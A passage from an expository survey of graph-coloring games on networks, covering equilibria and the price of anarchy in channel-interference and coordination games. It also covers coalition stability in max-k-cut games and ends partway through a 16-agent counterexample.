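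The last limit improves on the one above it by counting edges more carefully. In an equilibrium, an agent must have a neighbor on every other color that is at least as common as its own. Suppose s colors have one agent each and r colors have more. The s single agents all interfere with each other, each of them has a neighbor on each of the r larger colors, and any two larger colors have at least two edges between them. Together,

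m ≥ s(s−1)/2 + s·r + r(r−1).

In the example, s = 2 and r = 3, so the equilibrium requires 1 + 6 + 6 = 13 edges, which is exactly how many the network has. Escoffier and colleagues derive their limit from the fact that s can't exceed χ. They show that the limit is tight for every chromatic number from 2 upward and for arbitrarily large m.

Panagopoulou and Spirakis had already used larger versions of the same network. With n agents in two rows, an equilibrium can use n/2 + 1 colors when two are enough, which is n/4 + 1/2 times the minimum. This is the highest ratio possible for n agents when the largest group in which everyone interferes with everyone else has two members.

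However, Panagopoulou and Spirakis report that agents on these networks almost always find a coloring with two colors if a randomly chosen agent makes a random improving move at each step. They expected random moves to help on other networks too but couldn't prove it.

They also considered a leader who fixes the colors of a few agents before the others choose. Suppose the agents fall into r equal groups, with no interference within a group, and any two agents from different groups interfere with probability 1/2. The leader doesn't know the groups. It picks a random sample of agents, whose size grows with log n, and tries every way of coloring the sample with r colors. One of these colorings matches the groups. Almost certainly, every other agent then has neighbors in the sample with every color except its own group's. This leaves each agent only one good choice, so the network uses r colors.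 The method takes polynomial time but is hardly practical, because even with three groups, the sample size in the proof requires trying more than n³⁰ colorings.

### Why trees need far fewer

In a tree (a network without loops) with n agents, an equilibrium uses at most log₂ n + 1 colors. For 1,024 agents the limit is 11 colors, while the two-row network of the same size has an equilibrium with 513.

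The difference arises because a tree has one fewer edge than it has agents, while each agent still needs a neighbor on every color more common than its own. With so few edges, the groups of agents sharing a color must have at least 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, … members, from the rarest color to the most common. Each additional color therefore doubles the minimum size of the tree.

Escoffier and colleagues construct trees that reach this limit. They start with two connected agents of different colors. In each round, they attach a separate new agent to each existing one and give all the new agents the same unused color. After two rounds, the tree has eight agents and four colors, although two colors are enough for any tree.

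### When agents can move together

The bad equilibrium with 8 agents is no longer stable once two agents can cooperate. If A1 and A2 both join A4 on color 4, each gets 3 instead of 2. A3 then gains by switching to color 4 on its own. This leaves the agents in row B free to gather on one color, and the network ends up with two colors.

A strong equilibrium must resist coalitions of every size, and this game always has one. Kleinberg and Ligett (2010), in *Information-Sharing and Privacy in Social Networks*, who study the same game as a model of friends sharing information, and Escoffier and colleagues find it in the same way:

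1. Find a largest conflict-free set and give it a color.
2. Remove these agents.
3. Repeat with the remaining agents and a new color until none are left.

No coalition can gain. Suppose one could, and consider the member whose set the procedure chose first. This member can't join a set chosen earlier, because nobody in those sets moves and each was already as large as possible, so adding the member would create a conflict. Its new group must therefore consist of agents who were still available when the procedure chose its old set. The member gains only if the new group is larger than the old set, but then the procedure would have chosen the larger group instead.

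Escoffier and colleagues also proved the converse, that every strong equilibrium has this form. The most common color in a strong equilibrium therefore marks a largest conflict-free set in the whole network. Finding such a set is NP-hard, so finding a strong equilibrium is too. Letting coalitions move until none can gain can also take too long. Ducoffe, Mazauric and Chaintreau (2012) proved in *Can Selfish Groups be Self-Enforcing?* that even with coalitions of at most four agents, the number of moves can grow faster than any polynomial in n.

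The same procedure explains why strong equilibria use few colors. If N agents are left, χ colors are still enough for them, so at least one conflict-free set has N/χ agents or more. Each new color therefore removes at least a fraction 1/χ of the remaining agents. With 1,024 agents and χ = 2, at most one agent is left after ten colors, so a strong equilibrium uses at most 11. In general, Escoffier and colleagues give the limit

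χ − 1 + log(n/(χ−1)) / log(χ/(χ−1)),

which is 17 colors for 1,000 agents with χ = 3. The number of colors is never more than about ln n times the chromatic number. Kleinberg and Ligett reached a similar factor by treating the procedure as the greedy method for *set cover*, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible.

The trees with doubling groups can still end up with a logarithmic number of colors when coalitions can form, because the newest agents always make up half the tree and no conflict-free set is larger. These trees also have strong equilibria with two colors, but Kleinberg and Ligett construct networks where every strong equilibrium needs a number of colors proportional to log n, even though two colors are enough to avoid all conflicts.

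### When the best coloring is unstable

Panagopoulou and Spirakis showed that at least one coloring with the fewest possible colors is always a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium may not be a strong one, however. In the smallest example that Escoffier and colleagues give, two agents in the middle interfere with each other, and each also interferes with two outer agents of its own. Two colors are enough if each middle agent shares a color with the other's outer agents, and everybody then gets 3. But the four outer agents don't interfere with each other, so they can move together to a new color. Each of them then gets 4, and the two middle agents are left with 1 each.

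The only strong equilibrium of this network therefore uses three colors. Total welfare is 18 both before and after the move, so the middle agents lose exactly what the coalition gains.

Coalitions of limited size give much weaker guarantees. Kleinberg and Ligett describe a network whose agents can be arranged in a grid, where two agents interfere unless they share a row or column. With 3 rows and 100 columns, three colors are enough, one per row. If each column has its own color, the network uses 100 colors and each agent gets a payoff of 3. To gain, an agent needs a conflict-free group of at least four, which can only come from a single row. No two agents in a row share a color, so at least four agents would have to move together. The coloring is therefore stable against coalitions of up to three agents. In general, stability against coalitions of at most q agents can leave a network of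 n agents with n/q² times as many colors as it needs.

Escoffier and colleagues tried to reduce the number of colors by basing the payoff on the total number of neighbors of the agents that share a color, counted agent by agent, rather than on the number of those agents. If two colors suffice for a network with interference, every strong equilibrium then uses exactly two. The total for a conflict-free set is at most m, the number of edges, since no edge has both ends in the set, and it reaches m only if the set touches every edge. In a strong equilibrium, the color with the largest total therefore touches every edge, and the remaining agents don't interfere with each other. This change to the payoff fails with three colors, where a logarithmic excess is again possible.

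The excess is much smaller when the agents are links between devices and two links conflict if they share a device. If the devices form two groups and all links run between the groups, an equilibrium uses at most 2Δ − 1 colors, where Δ is the largest number of links at any device. The best coloring uses Δ colors, so the ratio stays below 2. Coalitions don't improve this worst case, but a strong equilibrium is easy to find here because computers can quickly find a *maximum matching*, a largest set of links in which no two share a device.

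### Running the game on wireless devices

Although each agent acts in its own interest, the game isn't easy to run without a coordinator. Each agent has to know how many others use each color across the whole network, and the potential argument applies only if agents move one at a time. *Distributed Game-Theoretic Vertex Coloring*, by Chatzigiannakis, Koninis and colleagues, addressed both problems for networks of small wireless sensors.

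The game runs faster if agents that aren't neighbors can move simultaneously. An agent that wants to move tells its neighbors, and moves only if no neighbor that also wants to move has a higher identification number. This prevents new conflicts, but the agents can still get into a loop. Suppose two agents that don't interfere each have a color to themselves. Each gains by joining the other, so they swap colors and still don't share one. To break such loops, each agent that moved returns to its old color with probability 1/2 if the joint move left Φ unchanged. The two agents then end up with the same color with probability 1/2 at each attempt. With high probability, the network reaches an equilibrium in polynomial time, and all the limits in the table still apply.

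One device, called the *Judge*, keeps the color counts and sends them out along a tree that connects all devices. The devices decide whether to change color and report their new colors back along the tree, and the Judge then sends out the new totals. The algorithm is distributed in that every device picks its own color, but it depends on the Judge to keep the counts and on memory that grows with n.

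In simulations with up to 250 devices, moving one at a time took about 20 times as many rounds as moving in parallel. Dense networks took longer than sparse ones because fewer devices could move at once. In tests of the parallel version on five to eight real sensors, all in range of each other, building the tree took about 0.75 seconds and one round of the game took about 0.13 seconds. One round was enough in these tests because no sensor could improve on its starting color. On a line of five sensors, building the tree took 1.8 seconds and coloring took 2.0 seconds.

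Communication was a greater problem than computation. A single message could hold only about 30 colors, and when more than eight sensors were in range of each other, lost messages led to inconsistent results. The team therefore added a version in which the devices keep broadcasting their colors, repair any conflict they detect and have the Judge count again.

### Limits on parallel methods

A single computer can find an equilibrium quickly, in time proportional to m + n√n. Using many processors in parallel probably can't make this dramatically faster, because *The Parallel Complexity of Coloring Games* (Ducoffe, 2016) shows that finding an equilibrium is *PTIME-hard*. This means that if a parallel method could find one in time proportional to a power of log n on a polynomial number of processors, there would also be such a method for every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary computer can solve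 in polynomial time.

The proof turns a logic circuit into a network. The circuit consists of two-input AND and OR gates, and the task is to compute its final output. This appears to require evaluating the gates in order, since a gate's output depends on earlier ones.

1. **Inputs.** Each input of the circuit becomes two agents. In any equilibrium all these agents share one color, the central color.
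2. **Gates.** Each gate gets three pairs of agents, one for each possible reason for its output. For an OR gate, the reasons are "the first input is 1", "the second input is 1" and "both inputs are 0". A pair interferes with agents on the central color if its reason is false, and the three pairs interfere with each other, so at most one pair per gate can join.
3. **Order.** Each agent in a pair also has a private group, which interferes with everybody except that agent. The agent can always join its private group, and later gates have larger private groups.

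With two inputs, for example, the central color starts with four agents. The two agents of a pair at the first gate have private groups of 3 and 4. The first agent gets 4 with its private group but 5 on the central color, so it moves. The second agent then gets 5 with its private group but 6 on the central color, so it moves too. At the second gate, the private groups have 5 and 6 agents. The first agent of a pair there gets 6 with its private group. On the central color, it would get only 5 without the first gate's pair, but 7 once that pair has joined. The central color therefore grows gate by gate, and the circuit's output can be read from the last gate's pair.

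Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, note that researchers have failed to find fast parallel methods for the hardest problems of this kind. Concha-Vega (2026), in *Is Graph Local Complementation Inherently Sequential?*, still treats a proof that a problem is among the hardest as a sign that efficient parallel computation is unlikely. A parallel machine can simulate a network of agents by using one processor for each agent and each edge. Ducoffe therefore concludes that an efficient distributed algorithm for finding equilibria is also unlikely, as is an algorithm that needs only logarithmic memory.

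This doesn't rule out smaller gains, such as the factor of 20 in the sensor simulations. It also applies only to equilibria of this game, not to all proper colorings. Frugal agents find a proper coloring with Δ + 1 colors in about log n rounds, but they stop as soon as they have no conflict, even if they could join a more popular color.

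## Labels that reward agreement

People who choose a messaging app, a language or a side of the road to drive on usually want to match the people around them. The payoff rule for such choices reverses the one for radio channels:

payoff of v = number of neighbors with the same label as v.

*Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) studies a version of this *coordination game* in which each agent has its own list of allowed labels. For instance, a customer choosing a phone company may care only about which companies her friends use, and some companies may not serve her area.

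In these games, an edge whose ends share a label is a *match*, worth 1 to the agent at each end, rather than a conflict as in the radio games. The number of matches is an exact potential function, for the same reason as the number of conflict-free edges in the basic game. Any sequence of improving moves therefore ends after at most m steps, whatever the agents' lists. Each move also raises welfare, which is twice the number of matches.

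### The same labels for everybody

If all agents can choose from the same k labels, the planner's task is easy. When they all use the same label, each agent gets 1 for every neighbor, which is the most it can get, so no coalition can gain by switching.

Agents that move one at a time may never all settle on the same label. Suppose a single friendship connects two groups of three friends. If one group uses label 1 and the other uses label 2, the two people who link the groups each have two neighbors on their own label and one on the other, so nobody switches. According to *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), such clusters can form when the members of each group do best by sharing a label, whatever outsiders do.

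Clusters can also make the number of equilibria very large. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (Xia, McAvoy and Su, 2025) analyzes a row of hubs, each with followers who have no other neighbor. If there are two labels and each hub has at least three followers and five neighbors in total, the followers copy their hub, so a majority of its neighbors agree with it whatever the adjacent hubs do. Each hub can therefore keep either label, and a row of 20 hubs has 2²⁰ equilibria, about a million. In simulated networks of 30 agents, tightly knit groups reduced the number of equilibria when agents wanted to match and increased it when they wanted to differ.

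The averaging argument from the basic game still applies. At least one of the k labels is used by at least 1/k of an agent's neighbors, so in equilibrium every agent gets at least 1/k of its maximum payoff, and the price of anarchy is at most k.

This limit is exact, because the two groups of k agents that Kun and colleagues used for the opposite game reach it. Each agent has exactly one neighbor on each label, so nobody gains by switching. Each gets 1, but would get k if everybody used the same label. In the same coloring, agents that want to differ get k − 1 out of k. Extra labels therefore reduce the worst possible loss when agents want to differ and increase it when they want to match.

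Kleer and Schäfer (2020), in *Topological Price of Anarchy Bounds for Clustering Games on Networks*, credit the limit of k on the price of anarchy to Anshelevich and Sekar and to Feldman and Friedler. They show that the price of anarchy can be much lower in sparse networks. An agent can always copy a neighbor, so in equilibrium every agent with a neighbor gets at least 1. The best average payoff is the average number of neighbors. If no agent is isolated and the average number of neighbors is four, the price of anarchy is therefore at most 4, even with 1,000 labels.

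Their theorem also covers agents with favorite labels. It limits the price of anarchy to 1 + 2ρ, where ρ is the largest ratio of edges to agents in any part of the network. This bound is at most 7 for a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. In random networks, the price of anarchy stays below a constant if the average number of neighbors stays fixed as the network grows, but it can grow in proportion to k if a fixed share of all pairs are neighbors.

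### Private and common labels

The loss can be unlimited when agents have different lists of labels. Suppose each agent can use only a common label or a private one that nobody else has. If all agents use their private labels, every payoff is 0, and nobody gains by switching alone to the common label because no neighbor uses it. But welfare would be 2m if they all used the common label, since every edge would match. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite, and Apt and colleagues note that such lists exist for every network. Sparseness doesn't help, because agents can't copy a neighbor's private label.

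Two neighbors can break the deadlock by moving to the common label together, which gives each of them a payoff of 1. When coalitions have at most two members, improving moves always end, so a 2-strong equilibrium always exists. The movers' gains add up to the rise in the number of matches, except that any change on an edge between two movers is counted twice. If two agents move, their gains add up to at least 2, and double counting on the edge between them accounts for at most 1 of that, so the number of matches rises by at least 1.

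With three agents, the same calculation gives 3 − 3 = 0. With four, the number of matches can fall. Suppose four agents are all neighbors of each other, and each has two followers who can use only that agent's private label. If the four move to a common label, each agent's payoff rises from 2 to 3, but together they lose eight matches with followers and gain only six among themselves.

### Three agents that never settle

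Apt and colleagues use coalitions of three to construct a game without a 3-strong equilibrium. Six agents, A to F, form the corners of an octahedron, so each is a neighbor of all the others except the one opposite. The opposite pairs are A and B, C and E, and D and F. Each of the four labels is available to three agents that are all neighbors:

| Label | Agents that can use it | Extra neighbor fixed on this label |
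|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, D | One next to C |
| 2 | B, D, E | One next to D |
| 3 | A, E, F | One next to E |
| 4 | B, C, F | One next to F |

Any two of these trios share a member, so only one trio can agree at a time. The agents can go around in a circle like this:

| Label of A | B | C | D | E | F | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | B, D and E go to label 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | A, E and F go to label 3 |
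| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | B, C and F go to label 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | A, C and D go to label 1, back to the start |

In the first row, D gets 2 from its matches with A and C. Moving to label 2 gives it 3, from B, E and its extra neighbor. B and E each go from 1 to 2. A, C and F each lose 1, so the number of matches stays at seven. The other three moves work the same way.

The circle alone doesn't rule out a 3-strong equilibrium, since an assignment outside it might be stable. Apt and colleagues therefore use the symmetry of the octahedron to check the other possible assignments, and find that in each, some group of at most three agents can gain by changing labels. They also describe a game with eight agents that has a 4-strong equilibrium but no 5-strong one.

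Strong equilibria always exist if each connected part of the network has at most one cycle, if all agents are neighbors of each other, or if the game has only two labels. With two labels, every member of a coalition switches to the other label, so the move doesn't change which members match each other. Members can therefore gain only from edges to agents outside the coalition. Each of these edges counts toward only one member's gain, so the total number of matches rises whenever every member gains.

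### How much larger coalitions help

A strong equilibrium has at least half of the best possible welfare. If all agents switched to their labels in the best assignment, at least one would not gain, so its current payoff is at least the number of matches it would have there. We can then set this agent aside and repeat the argument with the rest, counting only matches among those who remain. This counts each match in the best assignment exactly once, when we set aside the first of its two agents. Current welfare is therefore at least the number of matches in the best assignment, which is half of the best welfare.

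The ring of four shows that the price of anarchy can be 2. Suppose D can use only label 1, while A, B and C can use either label but all use label 2. B already has the maximum payoff of 2, so it won't join a coalition. Without B, A and C would still get 1 each if they switched to label 1. Welfare is 4, but it would be 8 if everybody used label 1.

For smaller coalitions, Apt and colleagues apply the argument to every group of q agents and average the results. For q ≥ 2, this limits the price of anarchy to 2(n−1)/(q−1), provided that a q-strong equilibrium exists. Their worst examples come within 1 of this limit. With 101 agents, it falls as follows:

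| Largest coalition, q | Worst price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite |
| 2 | Between 199 and 200 |
| 11 | Between 19 and 20 |
| 51 | Between 3 and 4 |
| 101 | Exactly 2 |

So pairs are enough to make the loss finite, but in a large network only coalitions that include a substantial share of all agents guarantee a small loss.

It can also be hard to tell whether an outcome resists coalitions. Checking whether an assignment is a q-strong equilibrium is co-NP-complete when q is part of the input. A profitable deviation is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists.

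The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network contains q agents that are all neighbors of each other. Each agent gets a private label, a common label and q − 2 followers fixed on its private label. When all agents use their private labels, each original agent has a payoff of q − 2. To gain by switching to the common label, it needs at least q − 1 neighbors to switch with it. A coalition of at most q agents can therefore gain only if it consists of exactly q agents that are all neighbors of each other. If the network for each label has no loops, the check is easy, and so is finding a strong equilibrium.

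### When neighbors disagree about matching

Some games model both people who copy the fashion around them and people who avoid it. *Conformists* get 1 for each neighbor with the same label, *rebels* get 1 for each neighbor with a different label, and *stubborn* agents never change their label. A conformist and a rebel with no other neighbors switch labels forever. A potential function would have to rise with every switch, but the switches lead back to the starting labels, so no such function exists for this pair.

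Both motives can coexist if the two agents at each edge either both want to match or both want to differ. Kleer and Schäfer study networks that contain both kinds of edges. If the two agents split each edge's value equally, the total value of the satisfied edges is a potential function, and the price of anarchy is at most 5 + 2ρ, where ρ depends only on the edges that reward matching.

*On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* studies games with two labels, in which each agent gives every other agent a weight, positive if it wants to match that agent's label and negative if it wants to differ. Such a game has an exact potential function if and only if the two agents in every pair give each other equal weights. Agents may also have a personal bias toward one label, and a strong enough bias makes an agent stubborn. Biases don't affect whether the game has an exact potential function, because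 a bias only adds a fixed amount to the value of a label.

Improving moves also end when agents have unequal thresholds, as long as all the agents with thresholds want to match their neighbors or all want to differ from them. An agent may need more than a simple majority to adopt a label, for example because the other label is worth more to it. *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) shows that adding stubborn neighbors can reproduce any such threshold, which is why the moves still end. Suppose a conformist has four neighbors and uses label 1 only if at least three of them do. It behaves like a conformist who follows the majority of five neighbors, one of whom always uses label 2.

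One-way influence removes the exact potential, but equilibria may still exist. Suppose all agents want to match and can use either of two labels. Let them switch only to label 1 until nobody else wants to, and then only to label 2. Moves to label 2 never make label 1 more attractive, so nobody wants to switch back, and the agents reach an equilibrium. Apt and colleagues report that with more labels and individual lists, coordination games with one-way influence may have no equilibrium, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

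Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Coevolution of Actions and Opinions in Networks of Coordinating and Anti-Coordinating Agents*, add opinions to the choice between two actions. Agents average their neighbors' opinions and are penalized for acting against their own. Earlier work had shown that conformists settle in this model. A population made up only of rebels, who prefer to act differently from their neighbors, also settles if influence is equal in both directions and all agents give the same relative weight to actions and opinions. If opinions matter enough, the rebels can all settle on the same action. The model allows populations that mix the two types, but these convergence results do not cover them.

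### Where conformists and rebels can settle

A mixed population has an equilibrium if no conformist has a rebel neighbor, because the network then separates into two games that each have a potential. Pei, Cao and Zhang (2026) prove this for any number of labels in *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games*. They also prove that an equilibrium exists if, for some label, at least half of each conformist's neighbors are either conformists or stubborn users of that label. If all conformists adopt that label, none of them gains by switching, whatever the rebels do. The rebels then face only each other and agents whose labels don't change, so their improving moves end in an equilibrium.

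*On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* extends the second condition to two hostile camps, whose members want to match their own camp and differ from the other. If these ties outweigh outside influence for every member, the camps can keep opposite labels whatever the other agents choose. The whole network then has an equilibrium as long as the remaining agents can reach one among themselves with the camps' labels fixed. They always can if their influence on each other is symmetric.

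If every edge joins a conformist to a rebel, then in equilibrium every agent has equally many neighbors on each of the k labels. Each conformist matches at least 1/k of its neighbors, so at least m/k of the m edges match. Each rebel matches at most 1/k of its neighbors, so at most m/k edges match. Both bounds can hold only if every agent's neighbors are split evenly among the labels. On the ring of four, with conformists and rebels alternating, the coloring 1, 1, 2, 2 is an equilibrium. With three labels this ring has no equilibrium, because two neighbors can't be split evenly among three labels.

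Pei and colleagues show that an equilibrium exists on any ring with three or more labels if and only if every conformist has at least one conformist or stubborn neighbor. A rebel has only two neighbors, so it can always avoid both of their labels. A conformist between two rebels would therefore keep switching to match them while they kept switching away.

When everybody is a neighbor of everybody else, the numbers matter in a less obvious way. Suppose there are three labels, ten rebels and no stubborn agents:

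- With six conformists on label 1, five rebels can use each of the other labels. A conformist sees five others on every label and has no reason to move.
- With five conformists, no equilibrium exists. If the rebels again split five and five, a conformist sees only four others on its own label and leaves.
- With three conformists, an equilibrium exists again. Two rebels join them on label 1, and four use each of the other labels. Everybody on label 1 then sees four others on every label.

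### Why large mixed networks keep moving

Deciding whether a mixed network has an equilibrium is NP-hard in general, but large random networks almost never have one. Cao and colleagues prove this for two labels, assuming that the average number of neighbors is small compared with the size of the network and that all types of agents occur at random. Such a network almost certainly contains a conformist whose only neighbor is a rebel, and the rebel's only other neighbors are two stubborn agents with opposite labels. The stubborn agents' effects on the rebel cancel out, so the conformist keeps switching to match the rebel and the rebel keeps switching to differ from the conformist. Pei and colleagues extend the result to more labels and a broad class of random networks.

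A single pair like this is enough to rule out an equilibrium, even if everybody else has settled. The theorem therefore shows that perfect stability is rare, but it doesn't show how many agents keep switching. To estimate this, Cao and colleagues use differential equations for the shares of conformists and rebels on each of two labels. In this approximation, lasting cycles are possible only if

number of conformist–rebel edges > 2 · √(conformist–conformist edges × rebel–rebel edges).

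For example, with 1,000 edges among conformists and 1,000 among rebels, cycles require more than 2,000 edges between the two types. In these cycles, the rebels leave whatever label the conformists gather on, and the conformists follow them. With fewer mixed edges, the equations have stable states in which all conformists share a label. In simulations with 1,000 agents and an average of 16 neighbors, the shares generally followed the predicted paths, but the errors grew when thresholds varied more among agents.

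Stability is even harder if agents see only some of their neighbors each time they choose. A conformist that usually follows the local majority may then see only the minority and switch. An outcome can last only if every conformist matches all of its neighbors and every rebel differs from all of its own, so a single edge between a conformist and a rebel makes a lasting outcome impossible.

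## Coalitions when the number of channels is fixed

On the ring of four access points, players can escape a bad equilibrium by cooperating. With A and B on channel 1 and C and D on channel 2, if B and C swap channels, all four payoffs rise from 1 to 2, even though A and D stay on their channels.

In the max-k-cut game, no single agent can gain by changing color in the best coloring, the one with the highest number Φ of conflict-free edges, but members of a coalition might gain by changing colors together at the expense of outsiders. In October 2026, a counterexample showed that this can happen in an unweighted network, contrary to what researchers had suspected for several years.

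### What a coalition gains and what the network gains

When a coalition moves, edges between two outsiders don't change. Let b be the increase in conflict-free edges between members and outsiders, and let r be the number of conflicts that disappear inside the coalition, minus any new ones there. Φ then rises by b + r. The members' total payoff rises by b + 2r, because an edge inside the coalition pays the agents at both of its ends. Subtracting one from the other gives what Gogoi calls the deviation identity:

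rise in Φ = total gain of the coalition − r.

When B and C swap on the ring, each gains 1. The edge between them has no conflict before or after the swap, so r = 0 and Φ rises by 2.

Larger coalitions can also gain without removing any conflicts among their members. Suppose eight agents are all neighbors of each other, with four on channel 1 and four on channel 2. Each also has one neighbor outside the group, on the same channel as the agent. Every agent then has four neighbors on each channel, so it gains nothing by switching alone. If the two halves swap channels, each agent still conflicts with three other members but no longer with its outside neighbor. The coalition still has 12 internal conflicts, and Φ rises by 8.

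If Φ is already at its maximum, the coalition's total gain is at most r. Each conflict removed inside the coalition raises its members' total payoff by 2 but raises Φ by only 1, so the members can create new conflicts with outsiders and still gain overall. In an unweighted network, every member gains at least 1, so a coalition that gains by deviating from the best coloring must remove at least as many internal conflicts as it has members.

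With two colors this is impossible. As in the agreement game with two labels, a joint move doesn't change which members share a color, so r = 0 and Φ rises by the coalition's total gain, with or without weights. The best coloring is therefore a strong equilibrium, and coalition moves must eventually end. Feldman and Friedler show in *A Unified Framework for Strong Price of Anarchy in Clustering Games* that, with two options, the best outcome is also a strong equilibrium when some edges reward matching rather than differing.

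### How large a coalition the best coloring can resist

With three or more colors, r can be positive. Gourvès and Monnot obtained the first results in 2009 and 2010, mostly for weighted networks. Carosi, Fioravanti and colleagues continued this work for unweighted networks in *Coalition Resilient Outcomes in Max k-Cut Games*, and Garuglieri, Madeo and colleagues followed in 2020 with *Optimal Colorings of Max k-Cut Game*.

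| Network | Number of colors, k | Coalitions that the best coloring resists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | 2 | All | Gourvès and Monnot |
| Weighted | 3 or more | Up to 3 agents, but not always 4 | Gourvès and Monnot |
| Weighted | At least n − 2 | All | Gourvès and Monnot |
| Unweighted | Any | Up to 5 agents | Carosi and colleagues |
| Unweighted | Any | Up to 7 agents | Garuglieri and colleagues |
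| Unweighted | At least (Δ + 1)/2 | All | Carosi and colleagues |
| Unweighted | 3 or more | Not always 16 agents | Gogoi |

Weights make coalitions more dangerous because a gain can be tiny. In an unweighted network, each member of a coalition needs at least one conflict removed, but in a weighted network, removing a single heavy conflict between two members may be enough to give every member a small gain.

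The proof for seven agents counts how many internal conflicts a coalition can remove. It only needs to consider coalitions in which no smaller group could gain by moving on its own. Such a coalition uses the same set of colors before and after its move, for two reasons. A member that took a color no other member was leaving could gain by moving alone. And if nobody took over a color that some members left, the others could gain without them.

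Suppose seven members use three colors. All members with a given color must leave it, and they have only two colors to go to. Five agents can split into groups of two and three, which removes at most 2 × 3 = 6 conflicts. The other ways of dividing the seven members remove even fewer:

| Members on each color before the move | Most internal conflicts they can remove |
|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | 6 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 5 |
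| 3, 3, 1 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 4 |

With more colors, the groups are smaller, and the seven-member coalition can remove at most five conflicts. It would need to remove at least seven, so it can't break the best coloring. The argument fails for eight members because, if six of them share a color, they can split into two groups of three and remove nine conflicts, more than the required eight.

The result for networks where agents have few neighbors also follows from counting conflicts. An agent in equilibrium has at least as many neighbors on every other color as on its own. An agent with two conflicts therefore has at least two neighbors on each of the k colors, and so at least 2k in total. If no agent has more than 2k − 1 neighbors, each has at most one conflict, and a coalition has at most half as many internal conflicts as members. With the 11 Wi-Fi channels, treated as if they didn't overlap,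 the best coloring is safe from all coalitions as long as no access point has more than 21 neighbors.

A coalition's move always raises Φ if the edges among its members form no loop and no smaller part of the coalition could gain. Carosi and colleagues extend this to networks whose shortest loop has g edges, where no coalition of up to 2g − 3 agents can gain by deviating from the best coloring. This exceeds the general limit of seven when g is at least 6.

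### Coalitions that go around in circles

Gourvès and Monnot showed that coalitions in weighted networks, unlike single agents, can return to where they started. They asked whether this could still happen if only coalitions without unnecessary members could move. Carosi and colleagues found that it could, using an example with four agents, here called P, Q, R and T, that are all neighbors. P and Q start on channel 1, R on channel 2 and T on channel 3. The payoffs below omit a large fixed amount from heavy edges that limit each agent's choice of channel.

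| Step | Move | Payoff of the agents that move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P goes to channel 2, Q to channel 3, and R and T to channel 1, all together | Each gains 0.01 |
| 2 | P goes back to channel 1 | 3.01 → 4.00 |
| 3 | R goes back to channel 2 | 0.54 → 1.01 |
| 4 | T goes back to channel 3 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| 5 | Q goes back to channel 1 | 2.53 → 3.00 |

The four single moves raise Φ by a total of 1.95. Since the agents end up where they began, their joint move must have lowered Φ by 1.95, although it raised their combined payoff by only 0.04. No potential function can rise with every move in this cycle, so the usual proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't extend to strong equilibria in weighted networks.

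A coalition can also lower Φ in an unweighted network. Suppose seven agents that are all neighbors of each other share channel 1. Six of them move to channels 2 to 7, one to each, and one agent from each of those channels moves to channel 1. Carosi and colleagues choose the remaining edges so that each of the 12 movers gains 1. The six agents that leave channel 1 no longer conflict with each other, which removes 15 conflicts, so Φ changes by 12 − 15 = −3. The starting coloring is an equilibrium, but Carosi and colleagues did not show that it is a best coloring. They still conjectured that best colorings of unweighted networks resist all coalitions, and Garuglieri and colleagues made the same conjecture after raising the limit to seven agents.

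### Coalitions of mutual neighbors

In practice, agents may cooperate only with others they know. If all members of a coalition must be neighbors of one another, the best coloring of an unweighted network always resists such coalitions. Carosi and colleagues prove this by showing that such a coalition can gain only by exchanging colors.

Suppose a group of mutual neighbors can gain by moving together from an equilibrium. A member that moves to a new color will conflict with every other member that ends up there. It gains only if it finds fewer neighbors on that color than it would by moving alone, so the number of members on the color can't have grown. No color ends up with more members, and the total number of members is fixed, so each color must have as many members after the move as before.

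Some of the members can therefore all gain by passing their colors around in a circle, each taking the color of the next. These members have different colors from one another both before and after the exchange, so r = 0 and Φ rises. The swap on the ring is the smallest exchange of this kind. Agents that make only single moves and such exchanges will therefore settle after at most m moves, in a coloring that no coalition of mutual neighbors can profitably change.

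A coloring that resists every coalition of mutual neighbors also resists every pair of agents. Two agents that aren't neighbors can't help each other, so if they gained by moving together, at least one of them could have gained by moving alone. But three agents that are not all neighbors of each other may still be able to gain by changing colors together.

### A best coloring that sixteen agents can break

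Gogoi found a counterexample to the conjecture in dialogue with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It works for three or more channels. With three channels, the network has 91 agents and 2,055 edges.

The coalition consists of 16 agents in four groups, A, B, C and D, with members numbered from 1 to 4. Agents in the same group don't interfere. Between the groups, the edges are as follows:

- Every agent in A interferes with every agent in D.
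- Every agent in B interferes with the agents in A and D that have a different number from its own.
- Every agent in C interferes with the agents in A and B that have the same number. C1 also interferes with B2, C2 with B1, C3 with B4, and C4 with B3.

The other 75 agents are outsiders that Gogoi calls *anchors*, because they keep their channels throughout. There are 25 on each channel. Anchors on the same channel don't interfere with each other, but every anchor interferes with all anchors on the other two channels. The members of the coalition also have some neighbors among the anchors:

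| Each agent in | Anchors on channel 1 | Anchors on channel 2 | Anchors on channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 6 |

If an agent has three neighbors among the anchors on a channel, for example, they are always the first three on a fixed list. With more than three channels, each channel beyond the third has 25 anchors of its own, and every coalition member interferes with six of them.

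At the start, A and D share channel 1, B is on channel 2 and C is on channel 3. The whole coalition then moves at once:

| Group | Channel | Conflicts with members, per agent | Conflicts with anchors, per agent | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 → 3 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 13 → 14 |
| B | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 14 → 15 |
| C | 3 → 2 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 9 → 10 |
| D | 1 → 2 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 3 | 12 → 13 |

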